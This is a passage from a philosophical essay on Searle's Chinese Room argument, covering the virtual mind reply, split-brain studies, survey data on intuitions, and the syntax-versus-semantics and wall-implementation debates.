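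Cole's first conclusion is conditional, and that is the bigger problem for the virtual mind reply. A novelist can write letters from two characters who disagree about everything, and neither character has a mind. Video game characters are also distinct from the console, but few people think the Chinese-speaking one really understands Chinese. The breakfast question adds to the worry, because nobody had rice porridge in Shanghai that morning, so the answer is either false or part of a fiction. This doesn't prove that no one is there, since a person with entirely false memories could still understand the question. But it means a coherent life story in the answers isn't enough to show that somebody is living it.

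The comparison with a novel is also imperfect. A novelist decides what each character says, but nobody, including the programmers, decides how the program will answer a question that no one foresaw. We therefore have no author to credit with the understanding instead. Cole explains well who the understander would be, but his argument leaves open whether there is one.

### The operator as a go-between

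The philosopher Tim Maudlin reached a similar view in a 1989 paper that was mainly about consciousness. He was skeptical of computationalism. He imagined a computer called Olympia, made of buckets that pass water to one another, and doubted that computation alone could make it conscious. But he still thought that Searle had "done nothing to discount the possibility of simultaneously existing disjoint mentalities", meaning separate minds that exist at the same time and share no thoughts.

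David Chalmers describes the operator as a "demon" who merely facilitates the causal links between symbols by making sure that each one is followed by the symbol the rules specify. The operator's conscious states don't matter, because anything that moved the symbols in the same way could replace him. Chalmers would count the room as "two mental systems realized within the same physical space", because the organisation that produces the Chinese answers is quite distinct from that of the operator's own mind.

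Chalmers's argument improves on Cole's in one respect. It tells the two speakers apart by the causal organisation that produces what they say, whereas Cole relies on what they say, which a clever fiction could imitate. The room has that organisation whether or not anyone outside reads the answers. But only someone who already believes that the right organisation is enough for a mind will count the second organisation as a mental system.

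Harnad does not believe there would be a second mind, and in the 1992 symposium with Hayes, Block and the computer scientist Donald Perlis, he called virtual minds "hermeneutic overinterpretations". As Hayes and colleagues summarise his position, symbols need grounding in the real world of objects, and a virtual world contains only interpretations. But Perlis held that if Searle memorised such a program, he would have a second mind that he was unaware of. Harnad's objection is fair if the only reason to believe in the second mind is that we can read the symbols as if someone had written them. It is less fair to Chalmers, who appeals to how the symbols are produced.

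Hayes objected to an earlier step in Searle's argument. He argued that a conscious man following rules is not really running the program, because a real implementation has to be mindless and mechanical. Block saw no reason why a real implementation could not be mindful, and he seems to be right. During the Second World War, Turing wrote instructions in English for human "computers" who worked on German codes without needing to know what the instructions were for. If their results were correct, it would be strange to say that nobody had carried out the procedure.

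The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose objects more directly to a hidden understander. He enlarges the room to the size of India and has the country's inhabitants do the processing. He finds it very implausible that carrying out the steps would produce a disembodied understanding that "does not impinge in any way upon" the consciousness of the person who carries them out. This objection rests on how implausible such an understanding seems, and is separate from his argument, based on Gödel's theorems about the limits of formal systems, that computation cannot explain consciousness.

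The larger example may weaken his case. If each of a billion people does a tiny share of the work, it would be surprising if any of them noticed what the whole amounted to. Cole made the same point in 1984 by imagining that each of his nerve cells was conscious and aware of the chemicals it received and released. The cells would find it absurd that squirting chemicals at one another produced someone who understood English, and they would be wrong. A component's disbelief is therefore poor evidence that the whole lacks understanding, although we know the cells would be wrong only because we already know that people understand English.

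Penrose's doubt is also partly about people, so we can ask whether a human head ever contains understanding that the person speaking is unaware of.

### Kaernbach's experiment

In 2005, Christian Kaernbach reported a behavioural test of the Chinese Room. Instead of Chinese, he used the arithmetic of a finite field, a small set of numbers whose sums and products always belong to the set. With the numbers from 0 to 4, for example, 3 plus 4 is 2, because counting returns to 0 after 4. Kaernbach replaced the numbers with letters, so participants would learn something like "D and E give C". They began with a table of the rules and eventually knew it by heart, as Searle's operator does in the memorisation answer.

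The participants who had not been told what the letters stood for mastered the rules but reported no knowledge of the letters' meaning, which fits what Searle says about the operator. To test the virtual mind reply, Kaernbach then compared the pattern of their reaction times with that of a control group who had been told. If the uninformed participants had some hidden grasp of the arithmetic, they might be fast and slow on the same problems as the control group.

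The two patterns correlated quite strongly, but Kaernbach could trace the correlation to memory load and to response priming, in which an earlier response makes a later one easier. Both effects depend on the letters and the rules, not on what the letters mean. He found no evidence of tacit knowledge of what the task was about.

The experiment probably could not have detected a second mind even if there had been one. Reaction times measure how quickly the participant carries out the steps. According to the virtual mind reply, the second mind exists only through those steps, so it could not speed them up, and Kaernbach would have found the same reaction times with or without it. No defender of Strong AI would predict a second mind here anyway, because a small table of letters is nothing like a program that can hold a conversation. It is also unclear how much there was to understand, since an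 element of a finite field is defined largely by the rules for combining it with other elements, much as a knight in chess is defined by how it moves.

So the result is evidence against the participants having unconscious knowledge, but we can infer little from it about whether running a much richer program would create a second mind.

### What split-brain patients say and do

The case for two minds is much stronger in people whose corpus callosum, the thick bundle of nerve fibres joining the brain's two hemispheres, has been cut. Surgeons sometimes do this to stop severe epileptic seizures from spreading. In the 1960s, Roger Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga began testing these patients. Sperry had already concluded from animal experiments that each divided hemisphere had "its independent mental sphere", according to The Scientist's *Split Brain Syndrome*.

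The tests rely on how the brain is wired. What a person sees to the left of the point they are looking at goes to the right hemisphere, which also controls the left hand. The left hemisphere receives what they see on the right, controls the right hand and, in most people, controls speech. *Split-Brain* (De Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes the classic findings. Patients could easily name a picture shown on the right or an object in the right hand. When the picture appeared on the left, they said they had seen nothing, but their left hand could pick out the matching object. A patient known as Joe saw the word "Texas" on the left and drew a cowboy hat with his left hand, but had no idea why.

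The two sides also failed to combine what they saw. When one patient saw "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right, he said he had seen only "dog", and with his left hand he drew a fire rather than a hot dog.

Joe's case might suggest that his head held two people, only one of whom could talk, but the evidence is mixed. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote in 1971 that "the idea of a single person" was "in difficulties". Outside the laboratory, however, the patients behaved quite ordinarily and said they felt unchanged. Even in the laboratory, the division was incomplete. Most patients could tell whether two line segments on opposite sides would meet if extended, and could see apparent motion between a dot on the left and a dot on the right. They could also report that a flash had appeared, and where, anywhere in view. De Haan and colleagues suggest that when earlier patients said they saw "nothing",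 they may have meant that they could not identify or name it.

Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017) went further in *Split brain: Divided perception but undivided consciousness*, testing two patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut. As the classic studies predicted, the patients could not compare pictures across the two sides of the visual field. But they could report that something had appeared, and identify it far more often than chance, whether it was on the left or the right and whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or in words. This remained true when they were confident of their answers, which Pinto and colleagues took as a sign of conscious seeing. They concluded that the operation divides perception but does not create two conscious perceivers.

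Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) offer another explanation, called cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere passes hints to the other. A slight movement of the eyes or face can be enough to signal where something appeared, or which of a few familiar items it was. According to Discover magazine, both of Pinto's patients had their operations decades earlier, so they had plenty of time to learn to do this or to develop other connections.

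Confidence ratings may not settle the matter either. In later experiments described in *Visual integration across fixation*, a patient called DDC was very poor at matching items across the two sides but felt very confident in his performance. He could combine the two halves when the task forced him to work slowly and deliberately. The researchers take this as evidence of slow, conscious integration, but working this way also gives two hemispheres more opportunity to cue each other.

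### New patients in 2025 and 2026

Surgeons rarely cut the whole corpus callosum today, so a new group of patients in Germany attracted much attention. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, tested three people whose corpus callosum was completely cut and one, BT, who still had about a centimetre of it at the back.

The three complete cases looked much like Sperry's patients. One woman, TJ, wore a blindfold while the experimenter touched her fingers. She could point to the spot with the thumb of the same hand 26 times out of 26, but she found the matching spot on the other hand only 4 times out of 30, which is no better than guessing. When the experimenter put an object in her left hand and asked what it was, she insisted that she felt nothing there, although that hand had just located every touch. She could not arrange coloured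 cubes into a simple square with her right hand, and she blamed her eyesight. Her left hand then made most of the patterns quickly.

BT showed none of this. He got all ten touches right within each hand and all ten across hands, and he could name objects in his left hand. Bekir and colleagues had expected the remaining fibres to carry only visual information. They think his brain may have reorganised in the six years since his operation. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* also reports brain scans that suggest a small remnant can keep the hemispheres working together.

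These were short bedside tests, some with very few trials. TJ, for example, tried only two patterns with her right hand. Another complete case, NR, arranged the cubes equally well with either hand. But the touch results are hard to dismiss, and make it unlikely that Pinto's two patients are typical of everyone who has had the operation.

The disagreement continued in March 2026 at a Cognitive Neuroscience Society symposium, *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes*. Michael Miller, who worked on the German study, reported that some of the new patients had done a computerised version of Pinto's task while a camera tracked their gaze, and that he found no indication of a unified control system. Edward de Haan, who had worked with Pinto, defended the earlier results in slightly weaker terms. The 2017 paper said that cutting the connection "does not create" two conscious perceivers, and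 de Haan now says that it does not "necessarily" create two conscious agents.

Christof Koch argued at the same session for two minds. He relies on integrated information theory, according to which a conscious mind is a system whose parts, as a whole, affect one another more strongly than those of any competing system. The theory implies that at some point as a surgeon cuts through the corpus callosum, severing a few more fibres turns one mind into two. Koch thinks BT still has one mind, while patients whose corpus callosum was cut completely have two.

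The behaviour fits his theory, but it would fit any theory on which a single mind requires a good flow of information between the hemispheres. Some researchers deny that requirement. De Haan and colleagues point out that on recurrent processing theory, which separates being conscious of something from being able to report it, a mind could stay whole even if its reports were not unified. Bayne (2008), in *The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome*, defends the "switch" model, on which consciousness moves back and forth between the hemispheres, so there is only ever one stream. The 2020 review, by researchers from both camps, concluded that the evidence was insufficient to say whether these patients have one consciousness or two. The new results strengthen the case for two, but they only show which information reaches each hand or speech.

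### From a divided brain to a memorised program

De Haan and colleagues propose a test that shows how far the comparison with the Chinese Room holds. Each hemisphere would choose freely among four options and show its choice by imagining something a brain scanner can recognise. If the choices are unrelated, two agents are probably making them.

The operator who has memorised the program would easily pass a test like this. If he were asked to pick a number in English and then again in Chinese, his answers would be unrelated. But this would convince no one that a second mind was present. In the patients, each hemisphere is living brain tissue that belonged to a conscious person before the operation, so the open question is mainly whether there are now two subjects or one. In the operator's case, the question is whether the memorised program is a subject at all, which cannot be settled by showing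 that the choices are independent.

The two cases differ in other ways too. A patient's right hemisphere had years of shared life in which to learn what "Texas" means, and it can still see and draw. The memorised program has only its rules and records. The hemispheres also work at the same time, whereas the program runs only when the operator deliberately takes the next step. Finally, the talking hemisphere can't name the object in the left hand because the information never reaches it, while the operator handles every symbol himself and lacks only their meanings.

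In a more drastic operation, surgeons disconnect a whole diseased hemisphere but leave it in the skull, with nearly all its links to the senses and muscles gone. *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* reports that such a hemisphere keeps a pattern of activity normally found in resting brains. No one knows whether it is conscious. Because it has the right biology but produces no behaviour, it is almost the reverse of the Chinese Room's memorised program, which behaves correctly but has no biology apart from the operator's.

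Searle could therefore accept that a split-brain patient has two minds, since half a brain might have enough of the causal powers he thinks understanding needs. But if the case for two minds holds up, he could no longer say that when a person sincerely denies understanding something, there is no understanding of it anywhere in their head. The memorisation answer depends on something like this principle, as does much of the force of Penrose's objection. TJ's left hand is a reason to doubt the principle, though not a reason to think that memorised rules could do what her right hemisphere does.

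## What surveys say about the intuition

If the operator's ignorance of Chinese does not settle whether anything else in the room understands it, readers have to judge for themselves. Most judge that nothing in the room does. According to the intuition reply, Searle's argument depends on this judgement, and we have little reason to trust it.

In his 1980 commentary on Searle's paper, Ned Block argued that evidence can and sometimes should overrule our intuitions about which things think. If certain robots turned out to belong to the same natural kind as people, we might have to adjust our concept of understanding to fit them, much as people stopped counting whales as fish. Daniel Dennett's commentary called the Chinese Room an "intuition pump", a term he came up with while discussing it with Hofstadter for a story that gets readers to make a particular judgement without giving them an argument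 for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by 2013 Dennett considered the Chinese Room "clearly a fallacious and misleading argument".

The label is not a refutation by itself, because a story can also lead readers to a correct judgement. The philosopher Paul Thagard proposes that every thought experiment in philosophy has an equal and opposite one. A good candidate for the opposite of the Chinese Room is Cole's story of conscious nerve cells that cannot believe that together they understand English. If both stories are equally persuasive, we need some other reason to believe one of them.

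### Crowds that compute

Anatoly Mickevich imagined people as computer parts before Searle did. In his story "The Game", published in 1961 under the name A. Dneprov, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium. For four hours, each of them receives binary numbers from one neighbour, does a small calculation on them and passes the result to another. The next day they learn that together they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The main character concludes that even a perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking.

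In 1974, the philosopher Lawrence Davis described a giant robot containing telephone lines and offices full of staff. The staff do whatever the correct functionalist theory of pain requires, so if that theory is true, the robot is in pain even if none of the staff are. Block's 1978 version is the best known. Every citizen of China gets a list of telephone numbers. Some citizens start by calling everyone on their lists, and anyone whose phone rings then calls the people on their own list, without needing to say anything. The lists are written so that the pattern of calls matches the pattern of nerve firings in the brain of someone in pain. The question is whether the population of China is then in pain, although no citizen feels any.

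Most readers find it hard to believe that the telephone network in Block's example is in pain, but they have less evidence to judge by than in Searle's example. Searle's operator carries out the whole program and can tell us that he understands no Chinese. In Block's example, each person carries out only a tiny part of the process, so no one's testimony is evidence about whether the whole is in pain. We have only our sense that a telephone network is the wrong sort of thing to feel pain.

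Block relied on this intuition in 1978, then told Searle in 1980 that intuitions can be overruled. The two positions can be reconciled, because his 1978 example was mainly about qualia, the felt qualities of experience, and someone could trust the intuition about pain more than the one about understanding. The inventor Ray Kurzweil shares neither intuition. He thinks a vast crowd simulating a Chinese speaker's brain would certainly know Chinese, and that we could not rule out that it was conscious.

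### The luminous room

In 1990, Paul and Patricia Churchland answered Searle in *Scientific American* with a parallel case. A man in a dark room waves a magnet. According to James Clerk Maxwell's theory, light consists of electromagnetic waves, which a moving magnet produces. The room stays dark, so the man concludes that Maxwell was wrong.

His mistake is about frequency. Visible light oscillates hundreds of trillions of times a second, but a hand can wave a magnet only a few times a second, so the magnet produces electromagnetic waves that nobody could see. In the same way, the Churchlands argued, our failure to notice any understanding when we imagine a man shuffling symbols is poor evidence against a theory of what understanding is. They agreed with Searle that the room understands no Chinese, because they thought it used the wrong kind of computation, and objected only to how he reached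 that conclusion.

The comparison counts against treating the intuition as decisive, but it gives little support to Strong AI. Maxwell's theory, which physicists have confirmed by experiment, explains why we can see some waves and not others. We have no comparable theory of how much computation, or what kind, would be enough for understanding, so we can't tell whether the Chinese Room has understanding that we fail to notice, as we fail to see the magnet's waves, or has none.

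### Is the room too slow?

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the intuition arises because Searle has slowed the computation down until we no longer recognise it as understanding, which is normally much faster. If a program needed a billion steps to answer a question and the operator took one second for each, a single answer would take him more than thirty years. Searle avoids this by supposing the operator becomes so practised that his answers pass for a native speaker's, but readers probably still picture a man leafing through a book.

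Dennett draws a different conclusion from the same fact. He argues that speed is essential to intelligence, because a creature that cannot work out what matters in its surroundings in time to act is not intelligent in practice, however complex it is. Pinker's view allows that a slow room might understand Chinese even though it doesn't look that way to us. If Dennett is right, the room might really lack something that a fast computer running the same program has, so Searle could be right about the room but wrong about computers.

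Tim Maudlin, whose own example was a slow computer made of water buckets, denies that slowness rules out thought or consciousness. He seems to be right about understanding. If we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we would not conclude that we had never understood our own languages. Dennett's point is more convincing as a claim about quick-wittedness, which Searle was not discussing. Maudlin's objection does not refute Pinker's explanation, because slowness could mislead us about the room even if it doesn't affect whether the room understands. But Pinker's explanation is a guess about why people judge as they do, and researchers would have to test it on people.

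### A clear case, or a hunch?

Searle thought the case was clear and his judgement more than a hunch. He said that the computer's understanding is "zero", not partial like his understanding of German. On this view, a theory that implies otherwise gets a clear case wrong, which should count against it.

The philosopher Larry Hauser objects that Searle infers "I understand nothing" from "it seems to me quite obvious that I understand nothing". He compares this to Descartes's argument that he could exist without his body because he could clearly imagine doing so. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Searle, because other people can check the operator's claim. They can ask him in English what the character for "hamburger" refers to, and he won't know.

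However, we have no such check for the system, and Searle also relies on intuition when he changes the example. To answer the brain simulator reply, he imagines the operator opening and closing valves in a huge set of water pipes arranged like the nerve cells of a Chinese speaker. He thinks it obvious that nothing there understands Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the operator's own lack of understanding is no longer the main reason to believe this. Readers rely mostly on the feeling that plumbing doesn't understand things, much like Leibniz's reaction to his mill.

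Other critics doubt that the ordinary word "understand" should decide the matter. Pinker says that Searle is only exploring when English speakers are willing to use the word. Jerome Wakefield defends a related objection, that a computational theory of meaning is a scientific theory, so we should judge it by what it explains and not by whether it fits what people already thought. Herbert Simon, one of Searle's original opponents, and Stuart Eisenstadt argued in 2002 that no one can settle whether computers understand without a definition of "understand" that provides a test. This demand is reasonable, but it applies to both sides. A critic who replaces the ordinary concept with a technical one has to show that the new concept still covers what people wanted to know when they asked whether a computer understands.

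### How philosophers answered

In October and November 2020, the PhilPapers Survey asked professional philosophers up to 100 questions about their views. The organisers invited 7,685 people, most of them in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 (23%) completed the survey. The Chinese Room was one of 60 extra questions, each of which went to a random sixth of the participants. The others could answer it if they wished.

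About 1,030 people answered the question on the Chinese Room. Of these, 67% accepted or leaned towards the view that the room doesn't understand, 18% that it does, and 15% gave some other answer. Counting those who saw the question but skipped it, 60% chose "doesn't understand" and 16% chose "understands". The figures for the randomly assigned group are almost the same, so the result does not seem to depend on who volunteered for extra questions.

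Among philosophers of cognitive science who took a side, 40% said that the room understands, compared with 19% of other philosophers. Knowing more about cognition may make the intuition less convincing, or people who already like computational theories of mind may be more likely to enter the field. The survey cannot separate these explanations. Philosophers of religion were slightly less likely than others to say that the room understands, and the same uncertainty applies to them.

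It is also unclear what the majority was denying. The question, as listed in PhilPapers' *Survey questions*, offers "doesn't understand" and "understands" without specifying whether these refer to the operator, the whole system or a mind that the program creates. Someone who accepts the virtual mind reply could consistently answer that the room doesn't understand, because they attribute the understanding to a mind distinct from the room.

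Other answers in the survey suggest that many in the majority do not share Searle's reasons. Asked what makes mental states be about things, 35% chose causal or teleological accounts, which appeal to links with the world or to a state's function, while 13% chose conscious experience. For a philosopher in the first group, the only obstacle to the room's understanding might be that nothing connects its symbols to hamburgers, and a suitable robot might do better. In addition, 39% said some future AI systems will be conscious and 27% disagreed, although 82% said the systems of 2020 were not conscious. Searle could accept this combination, since he thought an artificial machine could have a mind if it had the right causal powers. But the figures make it hard to interpret the 67% as a rejection of thinking machines.

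The majority shows that Searle's judgement isn't a personal quirk, and that most respondents still hold it after professional training. Any theory on which the room understands Chinese should therefore explain why so many informed people think otherwise. But the respondents had no evidence about the room beyond Searle's story, so the 692 answers rejecting understanding are not independent observations. If the story misleads, for instance by making the process seem slow and simple, it could mislead all of them in the same way. Philosophers also disagree about how much weight such reactions deserve. In the same survey, half counted intuition-based philosophy among the most useful methods and 29% rejected it.

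### What lay people say about companies and robots

Experimental philosophers study how people without philosophical training make such judgements. In *Intuitions about consciousness*, Knobe and Prinz (2008) asked whether people think of conscious states differently from other mental states. Their test sentences were about companies, which resemble Block's population of China in that many people jointly produce results that none produces alone. Participants rated each sentence from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Reuter reports in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness* that "Acme Corporation intends to release a new product this January" scored 6.3, while the claim that Acme experiences great joy scored 3.7. The claim that Acme "regrets" a decision scored 6.1, but the claim that it "feels regret" scored 2.8.

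This suggests that people readily credit a group with intentions but not with feelings. Lay people might then also credit a crowd or a room with understanding, as long as they think of understanding as more like intending than feeling. Gray and colleagues found a similar division in 2007, when they asked over 1,200 people questions such as whether a frog or a fetus was more capable of feeling hunger. The answers divided mental capacities into two groups, one for experiencing things and the other for abilities such as thought, planning and memory. Later studies that asked about one creature at a time found three groups instead, for bodily feelings, social emotions, and perception and thought.

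Critics have raised serious doubts about the company experiments. Sytsma and Machery (2008), in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, object that people might deny feelings to companies because companies differ from individual people in organisation and behaviour. Adam Arico noticed that only some of the sentences specified what the state was about. When he varied this separately from the word "feeling", that word made no difference. Adding a context, as in "McDonald's is upset about the court's ruling", helped much more. Phelan, Arico and Nichols asked whether people who ascribe a mental state to a company mean the company itself or only its members. Their participants tended to replace the company's name with a plural pronoun when the sentence was about a mental state, whether or not the state was a feeling. Huebner and colleagues did replicate the original pattern,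 but also found significant differences between cultures.

When people say that a company knows something, they may mean only that its members, such as its managers, know it. This possibility matters most for the Chinese Room because supporters of the systems reply need the whole to understand something that no person in it understands, and these experiments do not show that people would accept that.

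Unlike a company, a robot contains no people who could confuse the answers. In 2010, the same two critics of the company experiments told participants about a robot called Jimmy that could tell colours apart or avoid harmful stimuli. On a scale from 1 ("clearly no") to 7 ("clearly yes"), lay people gave an average of 5.15 for whether Jimmy saw red and 2.54 for whether it felt pain. Participants with a philosophical background gave only 3.48 for seeing red. Since lay people were more willing to say that the robot saw red, the PhilPapers majority may not reflect common sense.

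The researchers first explained the difference by felt valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant a state is for whoever has it. They suggested that the only states lay people deny to machines are those that feel good or bad. Sytsma abandoned this explanation in 2012 after further experiments.

Several philosophers responded that "seeing red" is ambiguous. It can mean having a visual experience or only detecting red things, which a robot can plainly do. When a later study asked whether Jimmy "experienced" red, the average answer did not change significantly, although people might answer differently about a colour that a robot dreamed or hallucinated. "Understand" is similarly ambiguous. Searle thought we say that an automatic door "knows when to open because of its photoelectric cell" only because we extend our own purposes to our tools. He would presumably dismiss a high rating for a robot's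 understanding in the same way. That is fair if the participants were speaking loosely, but he would need evidence that they were.

None of these experiments presented participants with the Chinese Room. The closest comparison may be *Zombie Intuitions*, which concerns philosophical zombies, imaginary creatures that behave exactly like people but have no experiences. Three studies of word use, four surveys and an experiment supported the idea that a word's most familiar meaning can keep influencing people's judgements even when the context rules it out. The name "Chinese Room" could have a similar effect, since people don't normally think of rooms as understanding anything. Researchers could test this by describing the same program differently to different groups. The descriptions could involve a man and "bits of paper" or a library and its staff, and the program's answer could arrive in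 a second or after thirty years. If participants' judgements changed with the wording alone, their confidence that nothing in the room understands would be much weaker evidence that nothing does.

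## Is a running program only syntax?

Searle also had an argument that mentions neither a room nor an operator, so it does not depend on how anyone reacts to them. He gave it in his 1984 book *Minds, Brains and Science*, and it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself neither is semantics nor is enough to produce it.
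4. So programs by themselves neither are minds nor are enough to produce them.

The systems reply does not apply directly to this argument, because it objects to inferring what the system lacks from what the operator lacks, and Searle makes no such inference here. If programs are formal, and form is never enough for meaning, it doesn't matter whether the program runs in a man's head, in a man with a library or in a computer. Someone could accept all of Copeland's claims about wholes and parts and still agree with Searle about programs.

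According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle supported the premise that syntax is not enough for semantics with the Chinese Room itself. If the operator's ignorance leaves it open whether the system understands, then the room shows only that a person can follow formal rules without learning what the symbols mean. But the premise implies that nothing gets meaning from syntax alone, and the system might be an exception. So the systems reply weakens the 1984 argument by removing the evidence for one of its premises.

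Searle gave a further reason in 1989, writing that formal symbols "by definition, have no meaning" unless someone outside the system gives them one. Logicians work this way when they list some symbols and the rules for rearranging them, and only afterwards decide what the symbols stand for. A rule that derives "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q" works the same way whether P is about rain or prime numbers.

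This definition of a formal symbol is fine for logic, but it cannot settle anything about machines. Georges Rey points out that the things a computation handles can have meanings, and normally do, but we leave those meanings out when we specify the computation. For example, Finnish words still mean something when a program alphabetizes them. Searle would rightly say that the words get their meaning from Finnish speakers, but the definition doesn't explain where the speakers' own meanings come from.

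William Rapaport rejects Searle's premise that syntax isn't sufficient for understanding. He has argued for many years that understanding is a kind of syntax, in which Chinese words connect to concepts that the system also represents as symbols. Many of Searle's critics don't go that far. They object instead to the premise that programs are purely formal.

### Recipes and cakes

In 1996 David Chalmers parodied Searle's 1984 argument by reasoning that recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake.

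The conclusion about recipes is false. A recipe in a book is only text, and text isn't crumbly, but a person who follows the recipe mixes real flour with real butter, and baking makes the mixture crumbly. Searle's argument has the same fault if "program" means a text in the first premise and a running machine in the conclusion. Daniel Dennett says that a program lying on a shelf can't cause anything, not even a simple addition, and nobody thought such a program could understand Chinese.

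In a running computer, millions of transistors change state, and each change causes others. Searle's operator looks at a character and finds the rule for it, but nothing in the computer recognises a symbol by its shape. People find it useful to call some voltages 1 and others 0. They could also call white bread 0 and brown bread 1, so that a toaster rewrites 0 as 1, and yet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, there is "no philosophical problem about getting from syntax to breakfast". On this view, AI researchers have to get semantics out of causes, not out of syntax, and that may still be very hard.

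Searle still has a decent answer to the parody. He can say that minds may depend on neurons as crumbliness depends on flour. A recipe specifies its ingredients, and following it with wet sand will not produce a cake, whereas a program does not specify what it must be made of. Believers in Strong AI think the right program will produce a mind whether it runs in silicon, in buckets of water or in a man with a pencil.

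Chalmers would reply that minds differ from cakes in this way. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (Ma and Kanai, 2026) summarises his principle of organisational invariance as the claim that two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same experiences. That is a substantial claim, and the parody doesn't support it. The parody shows that Searle's 1984 argument moves without justification from program texts to the machines that run them, but not that any machine has a mind. Even Dennett, who thinks programming "is precisely what could give something a mind", considered it unlikely in practice that the right programs could run on anything except organic brains.

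### The wall that runs WordStar

In the 1990s Searle offered a reply to the point about causes. Even if a running computer is a causal process, physicists can describe its voltages and charges completely without mentioning ones, zeros or programs. Searle concluded that it counts as computing only because somebody treats it that way. He called this point obvious and said he should have seen it ten years earlier.

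If Searle is right that computation depends on an observer, the computational theory of mind has no clear sense, which is worse than being false. Whether a person is in pain doesn't depend on an observer, so computation could not explain pain. The argument would also rescue his earlier claim that a stomach processes information as much as a computer does, since both would do so only relative to an observer.

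Searle argued that a wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern of their movements must match the formal structure of WordStar, an early word processor. If matching a program's formal structure is enough to run it, the wall is running WordStar.

Such a pattern is easy to find. Suppose WordStar passes through the states A, B, A and C during four seconds of use, while the molecules in the wall take up four different arrangements. We can then write a key that counts the first and third arrangements as A, the second as B and the fourth as C. Under this key, the wall has gone through the same states as WordStar. Hilary Putnam, a founder of functionalism, used a similar argument against it in 1988. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, use it to argue that computationalism has an absurd consequence: if the right computation is enough for consciousness, and any rock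 carries out any computation for a while, then rocks are conscious.

Block, Chalmers and Haugeland all reply that the key fits only the run that happened. Whether something is running WordStar also depends on what would have happened with different input. If the typist had pressed D instead of F, a D would have appeared on the screen. Nothing counts as pressing a different letter on the wall, and the key doesn't cover arrangements that never occurred. Rey adds that the states of a real computer cause one another in the way the program specifies. Haugeland also thinks that a symbol has to be something a system can reliably write and later read back, and no one can save a letter in a wall and open it the next day. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, define implementation so that the match between machine and program has to hold for all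 the inputs the program covers, not just for one recorded run.

These replies seem decisive against the wall example, but they have an odd consequence, which Maudlin's computer made of water buckets brings out. During any single run, much of a computer's machinery does nothing, because it is there for inputs that don't arrive. Removing it would change what the machine would have done with other inputs, but not what it does in that run. It's hard to believe that removing it could change whether the machine is in pain now. It's much easier to believe that removing it could change whether the machine understands, because understanding is partly an ability. Someone who has memorised one perfect Chinese reply doesn't understand Chinese, partly because they couldn't answer other questions. So the reply about unused possibilities is easier to accept in a computational theory of understanding than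 in a computational theory of consciousness.

### One gate, two functions

Bishop and Nasuto take a better example than the wall from a 2013 paper by Spencer and colleagues. It is a logic gate, one of the small circuits that make up a computer, with two input wires and one output wire. Each wire is at either 0 or 5 volts, and the output is at 5 volts only when both inputs are.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If 5 V means "true" | If 0 V means "true" |
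|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | false, false → false | true, true → true |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | true, true → true | false, false → false |

An engineer who takes 5 volts to mean "true" can correctly call this an AND gate, because the output is true only when both inputs are. Another who takes 0 volts to mean "true" can also correctly call it an OR gate, because the output is true when at least one input is. The reply to the wall example doesn't help here, since the gate would give the right output for all four pairs of inputs on either reading.

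But observers can't read the gate however they like. One of its two outputs comes from a single pair of inputs and the other comes from three pairs, and renaming the voltages cannot change that. XOR ("one or the other but not both") has two pairs for each output, so nobody can read this gate as XOR. Of the sixteen possible functions from two inputs to one output, the gate fits only two if observers must use the same labels on all three wires, and eight if they may label each wire separately.

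Bishop and Nasuto accept that fewer readings fit as a system becomes more complex, but say that some choice always remains. They are right, because an observer could swap "true" and "false" throughout an entire computation, and every AND would become an OR. But the screen responds to voltages, so a computer that answers questions in Chinese would still print exactly the same characters. It is hard to see how its understanding, if it had any, could depend on which labels people preferred. The gate example shows that we choose the names of the states, but it gives no reason to think that we also choose how the states are organised.

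The choice of reading matters more when we ask what a program is *about*. In 2002 Bishop described a chess program that plays against a human opponent and could equally well control a strip of coloured lights in an art installation. Each square of the board corresponds to a lamp, and the piece on that square determines the lamp's colour. The same program runs in both cases, and nothing in it determines whether it is about knights or lamps.

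This example supports Searle's premise about syntax and semantics better than the room does, because it doesn't rely on anyone's report or on any principle about wholes and parts. If one program can fit two subjects, the program alone doesn't determine which subject it is about. But the support is limited, because a program that could discuss hamburgers, geography and the weather in Chinese would have a far richer structure than a chess program, and might not fit any other subject nearly so well. The example also concerns the program by itself, so it leaves open what a causal connection with actual hamburgers might add. It does count against the boldest form of Strong AI, on which anything that runs the right program understands the same things, whatever its surroundings.

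### Simulating a brain

Searle illustrated his point about programs with a simulated rainstorm, which doesn't get anyone wet. He thought that to understand anything, a computer would have to duplicate whatever in the brain produces understanding, not just simulate it.

The brain simulator reply tests this distinction, because a program that copied every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain would process information just as the speaker does. Searle imagined a man carrying out the same simulation with water pipes, and concluded that even this would not produce an understanding of Chinese.

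His two categories seem too few for the example. A weather model resembles a storm only because people read its numbers as pressures and temperatures. The pipes resemble a brain in another way as well, because opening one valve really does affect what happens further along, as one nerve cell affects the next. Kanai and Ma therefore distinguish four relations:

- A machine *externally simulates* something when an observer treats its states as standing for the states of that thing.
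- It *implements* a computation when its physical states follow the steps of the computation for every input.
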